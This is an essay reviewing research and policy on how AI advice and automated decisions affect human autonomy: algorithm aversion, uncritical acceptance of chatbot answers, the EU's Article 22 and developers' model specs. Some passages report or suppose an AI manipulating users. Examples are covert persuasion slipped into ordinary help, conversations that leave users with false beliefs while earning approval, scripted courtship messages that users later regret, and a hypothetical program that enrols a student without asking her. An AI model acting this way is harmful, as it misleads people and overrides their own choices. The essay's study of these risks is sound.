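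*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people, collected over two decades. On average, people preferred humans to AI by 0.21 standard deviations, but this aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. It was strongest towards robots and in areas such as transport and public safety.

The general aversion to machine advice is weak and fading, though it could still matter for particular decisions. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but rated human and AI advice equally when they were only judging its quality. The gap was smaller when the matter had little to do with them. In a laboratory experiment, *When it really matters* (2026), people were less willing to use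 an algorithm when the decision was especially important, even though it was recognisably better than a human expert. This fits the idea that people want to keep control of decisions that matter to them, but they may also want a human to blame.

Many of these studies used simple tools that made one forecast or recommendation. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) says it is unclear how far the findings apply to chatbots, which people talk to repeatedly and use for open-ended work.

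### Supervising a drone with one button

People who reject a machine's advice may doubt its accuracy or may want to decide for themselves. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) separated these motives by making the machine's recommendations perfect. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short videos that ended in an emergency, such as a low battery or strong wind, and after each one had seven seconds to pick one of six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. In the first nine videos, one action would save the drone. Some people could pick any of the six. For others, the AI greyed out two, four or five of them, but never the right one.

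People with a single option almost always saved the drone, and they decided faster. They also felt less autonomous than everyone else and found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options did. The differences grew over time. After the first video, people with one option rated their autonomy at about 4.3 out of 7, compared with about 4.8 for people with six. After the ninth, when they had used the system for only about ten minutes, the ratings were about 4.2 and just over 5.

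The result supports the first step of the argument, since people minded losing the choice even though the machine chose perfectly, and it may also support the third. The researchers explained each crash to the person whose drone had crashed. People with one option hardly ever crashed until the tenth video, in which nothing could save the drone, so they missed most of these explanations. The experiment can't show whether they minded having no choice or learning less about why drones crashed.

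Two options were enough to prevent most of the loss in people's sense of autonomy, even though the AI had removed four, so feeling autonomous is weak evidence of having autonomy. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could use this to keep people content with pseudo-choices that make no practical difference.

Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also saved more drones. Accuracy was about five percentage points higher for each extra point on the autonomy scale. Feeling in control may help people concentrate, but saving drones probably also makes them feel that way.

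People may not put up for long with a job that only involves carrying out a machine's decisions. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers whose job had become typing applicants' details into an AI system and passing on its decision. Some began altering the details to get a different decision. They regained some control, but the bank could no longer rely on its data.

In *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether briefly explaining an AI system's suggestions makes its user seem more autonomous, as we would expect if people mainly want to understand the reasons for them. They showed 328 people videos of someone using eight applications, including a film recommender, a thermostat and a social media feed. Half of the participants saw versions that explained each suggestion. Overall,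 the explanations made no reliable difference to how much autonomy participants thought the user had. They did increase perceived autonomy for navigation, where knowing why the system suggests a route can affect what a driver does next. However, the participants were judging someone else's autonomy, and some of the applications, such as the thermostat, are ones most people don't need to understand.

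### The right advice for the wrong reasons

According to the four-step argument, Ana should care about an adviser's reasons as well as its verdict. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested whether people look for the reasons or the verdict. They first gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three chatbots.

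In one dilemma, a person must choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. Suppose a participant values caring for people more than achievement. The first chatbot tells her to go to the party because being there shows that she cares, so both its advice and its reason fit her values. The second also tells her to go, but because it will be good for her reputation, so only its advice fits. The third tells her to stay at home because she'll be a better friend in the long run if she doesn't overextend herself, so only its reason fits.

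When participants said which chatbot they would ask about such a decision, they picked the third in 40% of cases, the first in 31% and the second in 29%.

The first and second chatbots were almost level, although the first should have won easily if people simply wanted an adviser who shared their reasons. This makes it harder to conclude that people care more about an adviser's reasons than its verdict. Park and colleagues suggest that people like to hear the case for an alternative in terms they accept. Another possibility is that the researchers misjudged some people's verdicts, because they inferred them from the questionnaire and never asked each person what she would actually do. Someone who cares most about her friends might still think she should stay at home and prepare, in which case the third chatbot agreed with her about everything.

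Participants then considered using the same chatbots for new tasks, such as replying to an apology, screening job applicants or giving money to charity. The third chatbot lost its advantage, and more people wanted none of them. Participants declined every chatbot in 12% of cases when it would only advise, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. The advising and acting tasks were the same six, so the rise from 12% to 38% comes from what the chatbot would be allowed to do. The drafting tasks were different. All the choices were hypothetical.

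Participants with the clearest priorities among their values were the most likely to decline a draft, doing so 41% of the time, compared with 16% for those with the weakest priorities. Participants were no more willing to let a chatbot act for them when it matched both their reasons and their verdicts.

For *Position*, a paper that argues for AI that reasons as people do, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) described three equally accurate kinds of AI to 150 Americans. The first couldn't explain how it reached its answers. The second explained itself accurately but reasoned in a way that people would find foreign. The third explained itself and reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. Of the participants, 86.6% said they could imagine at least one situation in which they would prefer the third.

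That question sets a low bar, and the answers about particular uses are more informative. A clear majority preferred human-like reasoning in 5 of 16 areas, including moral advice, bail, military targeting and deciding which patients get scarce treatment. Many had no preference when the task was predicting the weather or scheduling a meeting. For self-driving cars and kidney transplants, most people called accuracy essential, but only a little over a quarter said it was essential that the AI decide as they would if they had enough time and information.

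The description may have influenced the result, because "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and the descriptions of the other two machines contained none. Still, the pattern across areas makes sense. People want to follow the reasoning when they might have to answer for a decision or dispute it, and they have little reason to dispute a weather forecast.

### Answers nobody checks

People are much less protective of their own judgement when they have a puzzle to solve and can ask a chatbot. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. Participants could consult an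 AI assistant, which sometimes gave wrong answers.

Participants could choose whether to use an AI assistant, and those who did mostly believed it. According to Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term*, they accepted its answers 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. They did some checking, since they accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, but not much. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny and overriding both intuition and deliberation. People who used the AI were also more confident.

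Across all three experiments, people accepted faulty AI answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. Shaw and Nave report that people accepted faulty answers more often if they trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less or did worse on tests of reasoning.

Some of this cognitive surrender came from a lack of effort. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned a 20-cent bonus for getting answers right and learned immediately whether they had. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20% to 42%. The result fits Kant's view that people remain dependent because it is comfortable.

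It is harder to call them foolish. A chatbot in 2026 nearly always gets such puzzles right, and someone who has learned this from experience has as little reason to check its answers as a calculator's. The researchers made this one fail much more often than people were used to. Raz would add that someone who checks every answer loses much of the benefit of having a better judge. But Ana did best by following her adviser in most matters and overriding it in the few where she knew better, and she can't do that if she accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

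*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that in longer tasks, people who relied on a chatbot's advice wrote more detailed answers but failed to check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) cites Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's finding that workers often put in less effort as their AI tools get better.

### What people ask a chatbot to decide

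Nobody's life depends on the price of a ball. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what people hand over in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of them worked, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models did the reading. One model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

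1. The conversation could leave the user with false beliefs about reality.
2. The user was handing moral judgements to the chatbot.
3. The user was handing over actions that depended on her values, such as what to write to a partner.

On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is less impressive because the scale had only four levels.

Severe cases were rare: a severe risk of false beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two each appeared in between 0.01% and 0.1%. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and under 1% of those about software.

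Users usually sought the chatbot's guidance voluntarily. They asked whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulating them and what they should do next, and they seldom objected to the answers. Some asked for every message in a courtship, and the chatbot supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying.

The ratings measure potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a user really values or does afterwards. But some users came back and described what had happened. In 0.018% of conversations, roughly 270 of the 1.5 million, there were signs that users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message the chatbot had written, and some of them said "It wasn't me." Another 0.048% showed signs that the user had taken on false beliefs. The researchers found no clear case of someone replacing their own moral judgements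 with the chatbot's, but a person who had done so might not notice and would have no reason to complain.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where people had acted against their values, since many said they regretted it, but above average where they had come to believe something false. People can therefore approve of a conversation because they haven't noticed what was wrong with it. The risks became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't say whether the chatbot, its users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.

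Sharma and colleagues rightly don't treat deference as harmful in itself. Someone who asks a chatbot to write to her ex-husband has authorised the message, so nobody has taken the decision from her. If she later regrets it, her regret is easier to explain with Scanlon's point that some choices matter because the result expresses the person who made them. A love letter or an apology loses much of its value if somebody else chose every word.

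### Open and hidden persuasion

A chatbot may also change people's minds without being asked to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI moved people's views by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.3 for expert human persuaders. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the humans' was too small to detect. AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to give to Save the Children, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

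Even a small effect could decide a close election if a popular chatbot moved everyone in the same direction. An open argument can also bypass a person's judgement if it rests on false claims, such as the adviser's lie about the conservatory. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

An assistant that slips opinions into ordinary help seems more sinister. Suppose Ana used a chatbot to plan her week, and whenever she set aside time to practise, it brought up how little most musicians earn. She could weigh each remark, but she wouldn't know that someone had set the chatbot up to change her mind, so she would have no reason to ask what it was leaving out.

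People show some resistance to a chatbot when they know it is trying to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed one of 60 British policy issues with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Disclosing this aim reduced the chatbot's influence on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. Telling people only that they were talking to an AI made little difference. People seem to be more wary of attempts to persuade them than of machines as such, as reactance theory would predict.

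### How the same person can resist and give in

Some of the conflict disappears when we separate what people say from what they do. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* calls trust an attitude and reliance a behaviour, and a person can have either without the other. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that most Americans say they don't trust AI, yet people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI's summary of its reviews than after reading a human's. Surveys that ask people to choose among three imagined machines measure the attitude, while Shaw and Nave measured the behaviour.

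That can't be the whole explanation, because people also resist in what they do, and Dietvorst's participants lost money by doing so. It seems to matter more whether a person already has an answer. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (July 2026) described research in which people gave too much weight to their own judgement and too little to an adviser's, even when they knew how accurate each was. They lost most with the best advisers. They behaved as if they believed the adviser knew more on average, but not in this case. Logg's participants also valued the algorithm less when the alternative was their own estimate. Someone who turns to a chatbot before thinking about a puzzle has no estimate to defend, and accepting the chatbot's answer saves her the trouble of making one.

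Some evidence suggests that people yield less to a machine's advice when they have to think first. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of slowing people down, such as making them decide before they saw an AI's recommendation. People followed fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations, but they liked these methods least.

People's responses also depend on whether the machine appears to take a choice away from them. A greyed-out button visibly removes an option the person wanted, and a chatbot that acts for someone makes the final decision. Someone who asks a chatbot a question sees no such loss, because she wanted the answer and can ignore it, so she has no threatened freedom to restore. Park's participants made roughly this distinction, since many refused to let a chatbot act but few refused its advice. But if someone follows advice without examining it,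 the result is the same as if the chatbot had acted for her.

Seeing a machine make mistakes also makes people wary of it. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm go wrong, and Shaw and Nave's rejected twice as many bad answers when they were paid for accuracy and got immediate feedback. In ordinary life, people often learn that a chatbot was wrong much later or not at all, so they have little to make them wary.

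The evidence therefore suggests that people guard the act of deciding more carefully than the thinking that should precede it. This is a problem for the view that people resist because they want to learn and reflect, since someone who wants that should mind accepting an unexamined answer at least as much as being denied the choice. Some people evidently do, and those who enjoy thinking accepted unexamined answers less often. But if a program submitted Ana's medical school forms without asking her, she would be furious whether or not she enjoys thinking. If she asked it which of her two offers to accept, she might follow its recommendation and feel that she had made up her own mind, though she would know no more about why medicine was the better choice than if the program had enrolled her.

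## What respect for autonomy asks of machines that decide or advise

To respect Ana's autonomy, a designer could require her to press a "Confirm" button before any program acts. This would protect the act of deciding, which people already guard fairly well, but not the thinking that should come first. Most serious proposals try to protect the thinking too, which is difficult because a measure that protects one part of the thinking can damage another.

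### Keeping people's skills in use

*Autonomy by Design*, by Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), is about people who make decisions with a machine's help, such as doctors and drivers. A person can lose autonomy in one area of work and keep it everywhere else. Buijsman et al. think autonomy in an area requires both the skill to make informed judgements and the ability to form one's own values about the work.

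Skill suffers partly because AI systems seldom show when they are failing. A broken shovel looks broken, and a radiologist can see that a patient has breathed during a scan. But an image classifier that relies too much on colour may mistake another bright yellow object for a banana, and nothing in its answer shows that the guess is bad. Skill can also fail to develop. In one study that Buijsman and colleagues cite, students gave each other good feedback while an AI tool prompted them, then wrote shorter and vaguer comments without it.

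People's values can shift without their noticing. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, using an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that side. Only 10% of people noticed the slant when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't.

Buijsman and colleagues propose several remedies:

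1. Warnings. A system could tell its user when a case is unlike the ones it learned from, or when it may have missed something. NarxCare, which predicts whether patients are addicted to opioids, can count painkillers that someone bought for a pet. A note that a vet prescribed them would tell the doctor to discount the prediction.
2. Separate jobs. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, replacing the usual two radiologists. If either suspected cancer, the patient had further tests. This saved work and detected more cancers, and the radiologist kept practising.
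3. Regular practice without the machine, like the training that pilots must repeat.
4. "Positive friction", meaning small obstacles that make people stop and think about what they value.

Ana gained by overriding her adviser only if she could tell which choices to keep, and warnings would help with that. Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 are unusual. It reads 95% of the ordinary scans correctly and 60% of the unusual ones, while a doctor reads 85% of either kind correctly. The system alone gets 915 right and the doctor alone gets 850. If the system warns the doctor about the unusual scans and the doctor reads those, together they get 940 right.

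Researchers have hardly tested these remedies. Buijsman and colleagues say that evidence for warnings and friction is still lacking, and they know of no evidence on whether practice helps people cope with a system that hides its failures. They also accept that some skills aren't worth keeping. Few people miss mental arithmetic, provided they learned enough of it to understand numbers. But someone has to decide which skills people can do without, and an employer who is saving money on training may judge this poorly.

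### George's next hobby

Buijsman and colleagues also want systems to adapt to each user's values so that users don't have to adapt to the system. This would help people whose values differ from the mostly Western ones in today's chatbots. But a system that adapts too well could keep a person from changing. Ammann imagines a man named George who asks an AI assistant what hobby to take up or what community to join. If the assistant serves only the values he already has, or tries to make him more predictable, he is less likely to find something new to care about.

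Suppose George's past is full of running and military history. The assistant suggests trail running and a battlefield tour, and he enjoys both. It now has more evidence of his tastes, so next time it makes similar suggestions with more confidence. It never mentions the local choir, because nothing in his record suggests he would like singing, and the record will stay that way if he never tries it. Nobody has lied to George or pressured him, and every suggestion was good. The result resembles value collapse, though no one has given him a score to pursue.

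Ammann makes the same point about a firm that uses AI to sort job applications. A manager who reads the applications herself may come across an unusual one and realise that the firm needs something it never thought to ask for. A program that ranks applicants by the existing criteria gives her no such chance, and the better it ranks them, the fewer unusual applications she will see.

George's friends might also have suggested running, but the assistant knows of far more hobbies than they do. It could include one suggestion unlike anything he has liked before, and tell him so. Most such suggestions would bore him, so he should be able to choose how many he gets.

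A more ambitious idea is to build machines that keep as many options open as possible for the people they help, without guessing what those people want. But an automatic pilot that gives options too much weight will work against a human pilot who is trying to land, because hovering leaves more options open. George, too, will have to stop sampling hobbies if he wants to become good at one.

### Helping people work out what they value

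The assistant might do better if it asked George what he gets out of running. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes assistants that help users clarify their values as well as act on them. It criticizes most systems for learning only what people choose. If a man puts his career ahead of his relationships, his choices look the same whether he is ambitious or under pressure from other people. The paper calls for systems that use "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about and why, which users could inspect and dispute.

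In their example, a user says she is interested in healthy living. An ordinary assistant might try to improve her test results, while theirs would ask what she cares about in health. She might answer that she wants to feel lively and enjoy moving.

Some of the same researchers have tried a related method with groups. A language model interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some began by saying that it should tell her not to have one, because of what the Bible says. When the interviewer asked them to reflect, they turned out to care whether she could talk to mentors she trusted and connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged which values it would be wiser to follow in that situation. In a representative sample, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't chosen.

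This approach is useful to people who, like Ana, don't yet know quite what they want. It resembles the reflection that Frankfurt and Dworkin describe, except that the assistant asks the questions, and its questions aren't neutral. One version of the method excludes anything that is only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth, so a man who loves making money for its own sake would have to explain himself further. Users may also accept an attractive description of their values because the assistant offers it. People in the choice-blindness experiments warmly defended choices they had never made, and people would probably defend values they had never held just as easily.

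Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to tell reliably whether an assistant is helping someone think or subtly manipulating her. It would help if the assistant asked for her own answer before suggesting one, and raised the question again a month later.

### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) concerns an AI far more capable than any human, acting for humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky wanted such a machine to work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed, rather than on what people want today.

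In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful machine gives him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky hoped to treat moral mistakes in the same way, so that the machine wouldn't make one generation's errors permanent. Kant objected to the synod's unchangeable creed for much the same reason.

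Suppose a program works out that, after a summer in an orchestra and a year of thought, Ana would choose medicine, so it enrols her now. The conclusion is hers in one respect, because it follows from her own values by steps she would accept. She is much better off than Beth, whose new values came from brainwashers. In Enoch's terms, the program gives her non-alienation without sovereignty.

But Ana finds herself in a lecture hall without knowing why she would have chosen medicine. She would have known if she had thought about it for a year, and the year would also have changed her. If Callard is right that people have to take part in coming to value something, the program has given Ana the choice she would have made after a change she hasn't gone through.

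There may also be no single answer for the program to find. The diamond is in box B whatever Fred thinks, but Ana might choose music after a summer with an inspiring conductor and medicine after a summer with a bully, and she would know more in either case. Yudkowsky recognised that extrapolations could diverge, called this "spread", and thought the machine should be cautious where there was a lot of it. That seems right, but it means the method offers least guidance where a person's values are still forming. The program would be choosing for Ana if it picked one of the two summers and acted on the result.

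So a conclusion that Ana would have reached isn't fully hers until she reaches it, or at least understands and accepts it. The program could still tell her its prediction and what might prove it wrong. She could then examine the reasoning herself, much as Gillian could have used the pill to finish her own thinking sooner. Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly say that his proposal was never about careers, and that if people would, on reflection, want to run their own lives, a machine that extrapolated correctly would let them. But their freedom would then depend on the machine extrapolating correctly.

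### What developers have promised

Chatbots make small guesses of this kind all the time. OpenAI sets out how its models should handle them in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants them to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the five is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

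Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example from the Spec in which a model comparing job offers may use priorities the user has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. Similarly, a model that remembered Ana's worries about money could consider them when comparing her two offers, but it would have to tell her so.

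Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes other cases. A model may help someone reconsider before sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what he wants as a decision he has made. OpenAI considers it paternalistic for a model to secretly decide what users really want. If a user has asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate dessert, the model should ask him once whether he wants to make an exception, and place the order if he does. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask.

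The dessert rule gives priority to what the user wants now over what he wanted when he gave the instruction. Ulysses' sailors ignored his shouts to be untied, but a model following this rule would have untied him after checking that he was sure. The rule is a sensible default for desserts because a wrong guess does little harm, but it does little for someone who really wants to be held to his earlier decision.

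thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Nor do OpenAI's models fully follow the document yet, as the company concedes in CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its chatbot Claude to have. It says Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and respect people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

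Anthropic's constitution accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn programming. The constitution also accepts trusting a source one can't check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and the trust depends on that reliability. By this standard, people who accept a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles nearly as often as its right ones are trusting it badly, even if it is usually right.

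Both companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them. They also have a commercial reason to please users, who sometimes give high ratings to conversations that leave them with false beliefs. The standard of what a user "would endorse on reflection" is a small-scale version of extrapolated volition and raises the same problem of who does the reflecting. The safest way to use a guess about what a user would endorse is to ask the user about it.

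### The legal right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A typical example is an automatic refusal of credit. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view, and contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

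These safeguards fit the argument's third step well, since they give people some access to the reasons for a decision and a way to get it revised. The weak point is the word "solely", because a bank could employ someone to approve whatever the computer recommends. Regulators say such token involvement doesn't count, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. But someone with formal authority to overrule a computer may be afraid to use it. Buijsman and colleagues report that doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk losing their licences.

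The EU has a separate law for people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. According to Ponce Del Castillo's *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (2026), it provides for human review of decisions that automated systems support, as well as those they make. This covers some of the cases that "solely" leaves out.

The European Commission has proposed a set of changes, called the Digital Omnibus, that may soon weaken Article 22. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, argues that under these changes a company could justify automation as necessary merely because it had designed its service that way. EU member states agreed their position on the package in October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had yet to adopt one, so the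 existing rule still applies.

Even when it applies in full, Article 22 entitles a person only to have another human involved in the decision, not to make it herself, and that human may be worse at the job than the machine. It also barely covers advice. If Ana asks a chatbot which offer to accept and follows its answer without thinking, no one has made an automated decision about her.

### What it costs to insist on a human

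Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4, a language model much weaker than those of 2026, scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Leaving doctors in charge therefore lost most of the accuracy GPT-4 could have added.

The pattern also appears outside medicine. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that humans and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the human alone was better than the AI, and to harm results when the AI alone was better.

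Someone who insists on a human decision in such cases has to justify it to the people the human misjudges, as Gillian would have had to justify her pill to the islander. Those people can also object on grounds of autonomy. A patient who dies of a missed cancer can make no more choices, and a family that waits months for an official to approve its rent money has fewer choices in the meantime. Human decision-makers are also not always good enough to justify the wait.

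Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, accepts that human judgement can be biased, corrupt or tired, and assumes for the sake of argument that AI does every task flawlessly. People would still have to decide what the tasks were for, and be able to ask for reasons, challenge results, and refuse or change the arrangement. A program could apply a hospital's rule for ranking patients perfectly even if the hospital had chosen the wrong rule. Yao worries that people could lose these abilities unnoticed while the work kept getting better, because a report can be well written even if nobody in the office could defend it.

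This is a good reason to keep people in charge of machines' goals and to make sure that enough people can tell whether the machines meet them. It doesn't show that a human should make each decision. Yao adds that a right to refuse isn't meaningful if using it brings delay or worse service. But where machines are faster and better, anyone who refuses them will get slower or worse service, and no designer can prevent that entirely.

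### A diagnosis, a benefits claim and a career

A diagnosis depends on facts about the patient's body, and hardly anyone expresses who they are through their diagnosis. If a machine diagnoses better than her doctor, a patient has good reason to want its answer and little reason to care that the doctor didn't work it out. Catching a tumour matters more than a doctor's interest in exercising skill. Hospitals still need some doctors who can diagnose unaided, to check the machine and take over when it fails, but they can keep up that skill by practising on old cases. But Deber's patients wanted a part in deciding how to treat their illness, and the machine should set out the treatments and leave that choice to the patient.

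People who claim benefits don't decide their own claims, but they need a prompt and correct answer, reasons they can follow, and an appeal that can change the result. Requiring an official to decide every claim could make them wait longer without making the answer fairer. An agency could let a machine approve clear claims at once and send its proposed refusals to an official with the time and authority to overrule them.

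Reviewing cases one at a time isn't enough, though. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated what welfare claimants had earned each fortnight by averaging their annual income, and used those estimates to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people. For anyone with irregular work, the method could produce a debt that didn't exist. An official who checked the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. The claimants needed someone who could question the averaging itself. In a similar example from Yao, an applicant gets a correct decision from a public agency but can't find anyone to explain why the rule is as it is.

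Requiring a human to decide has the fewest drawbacks and protects autonomy most in Ana's choice of career. If she chooses badly, most of the loss is hers, and she can get as much help as she likes. A program designed to respect her autonomy would prompt her to say which way she was leaning before it showed its recommendation, since people defer less once they have an answer of their own. It would then list which of her priorities it had assumed, and what she could find out before the end of the month that might change its advice. If she still wanted the program to choose, it could, because she would have authorised it.

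Another reason for such a program to hold back applies much less to a human adviser. Mill thought that people learn from one another's experiments in living. An adviser with a bias against music steers a few dozen students away from it, and other advisers have other biases. If most students consulted the same program, it could steer nearly all of them the same way, and few would try the careers that might show its advice was wrong.
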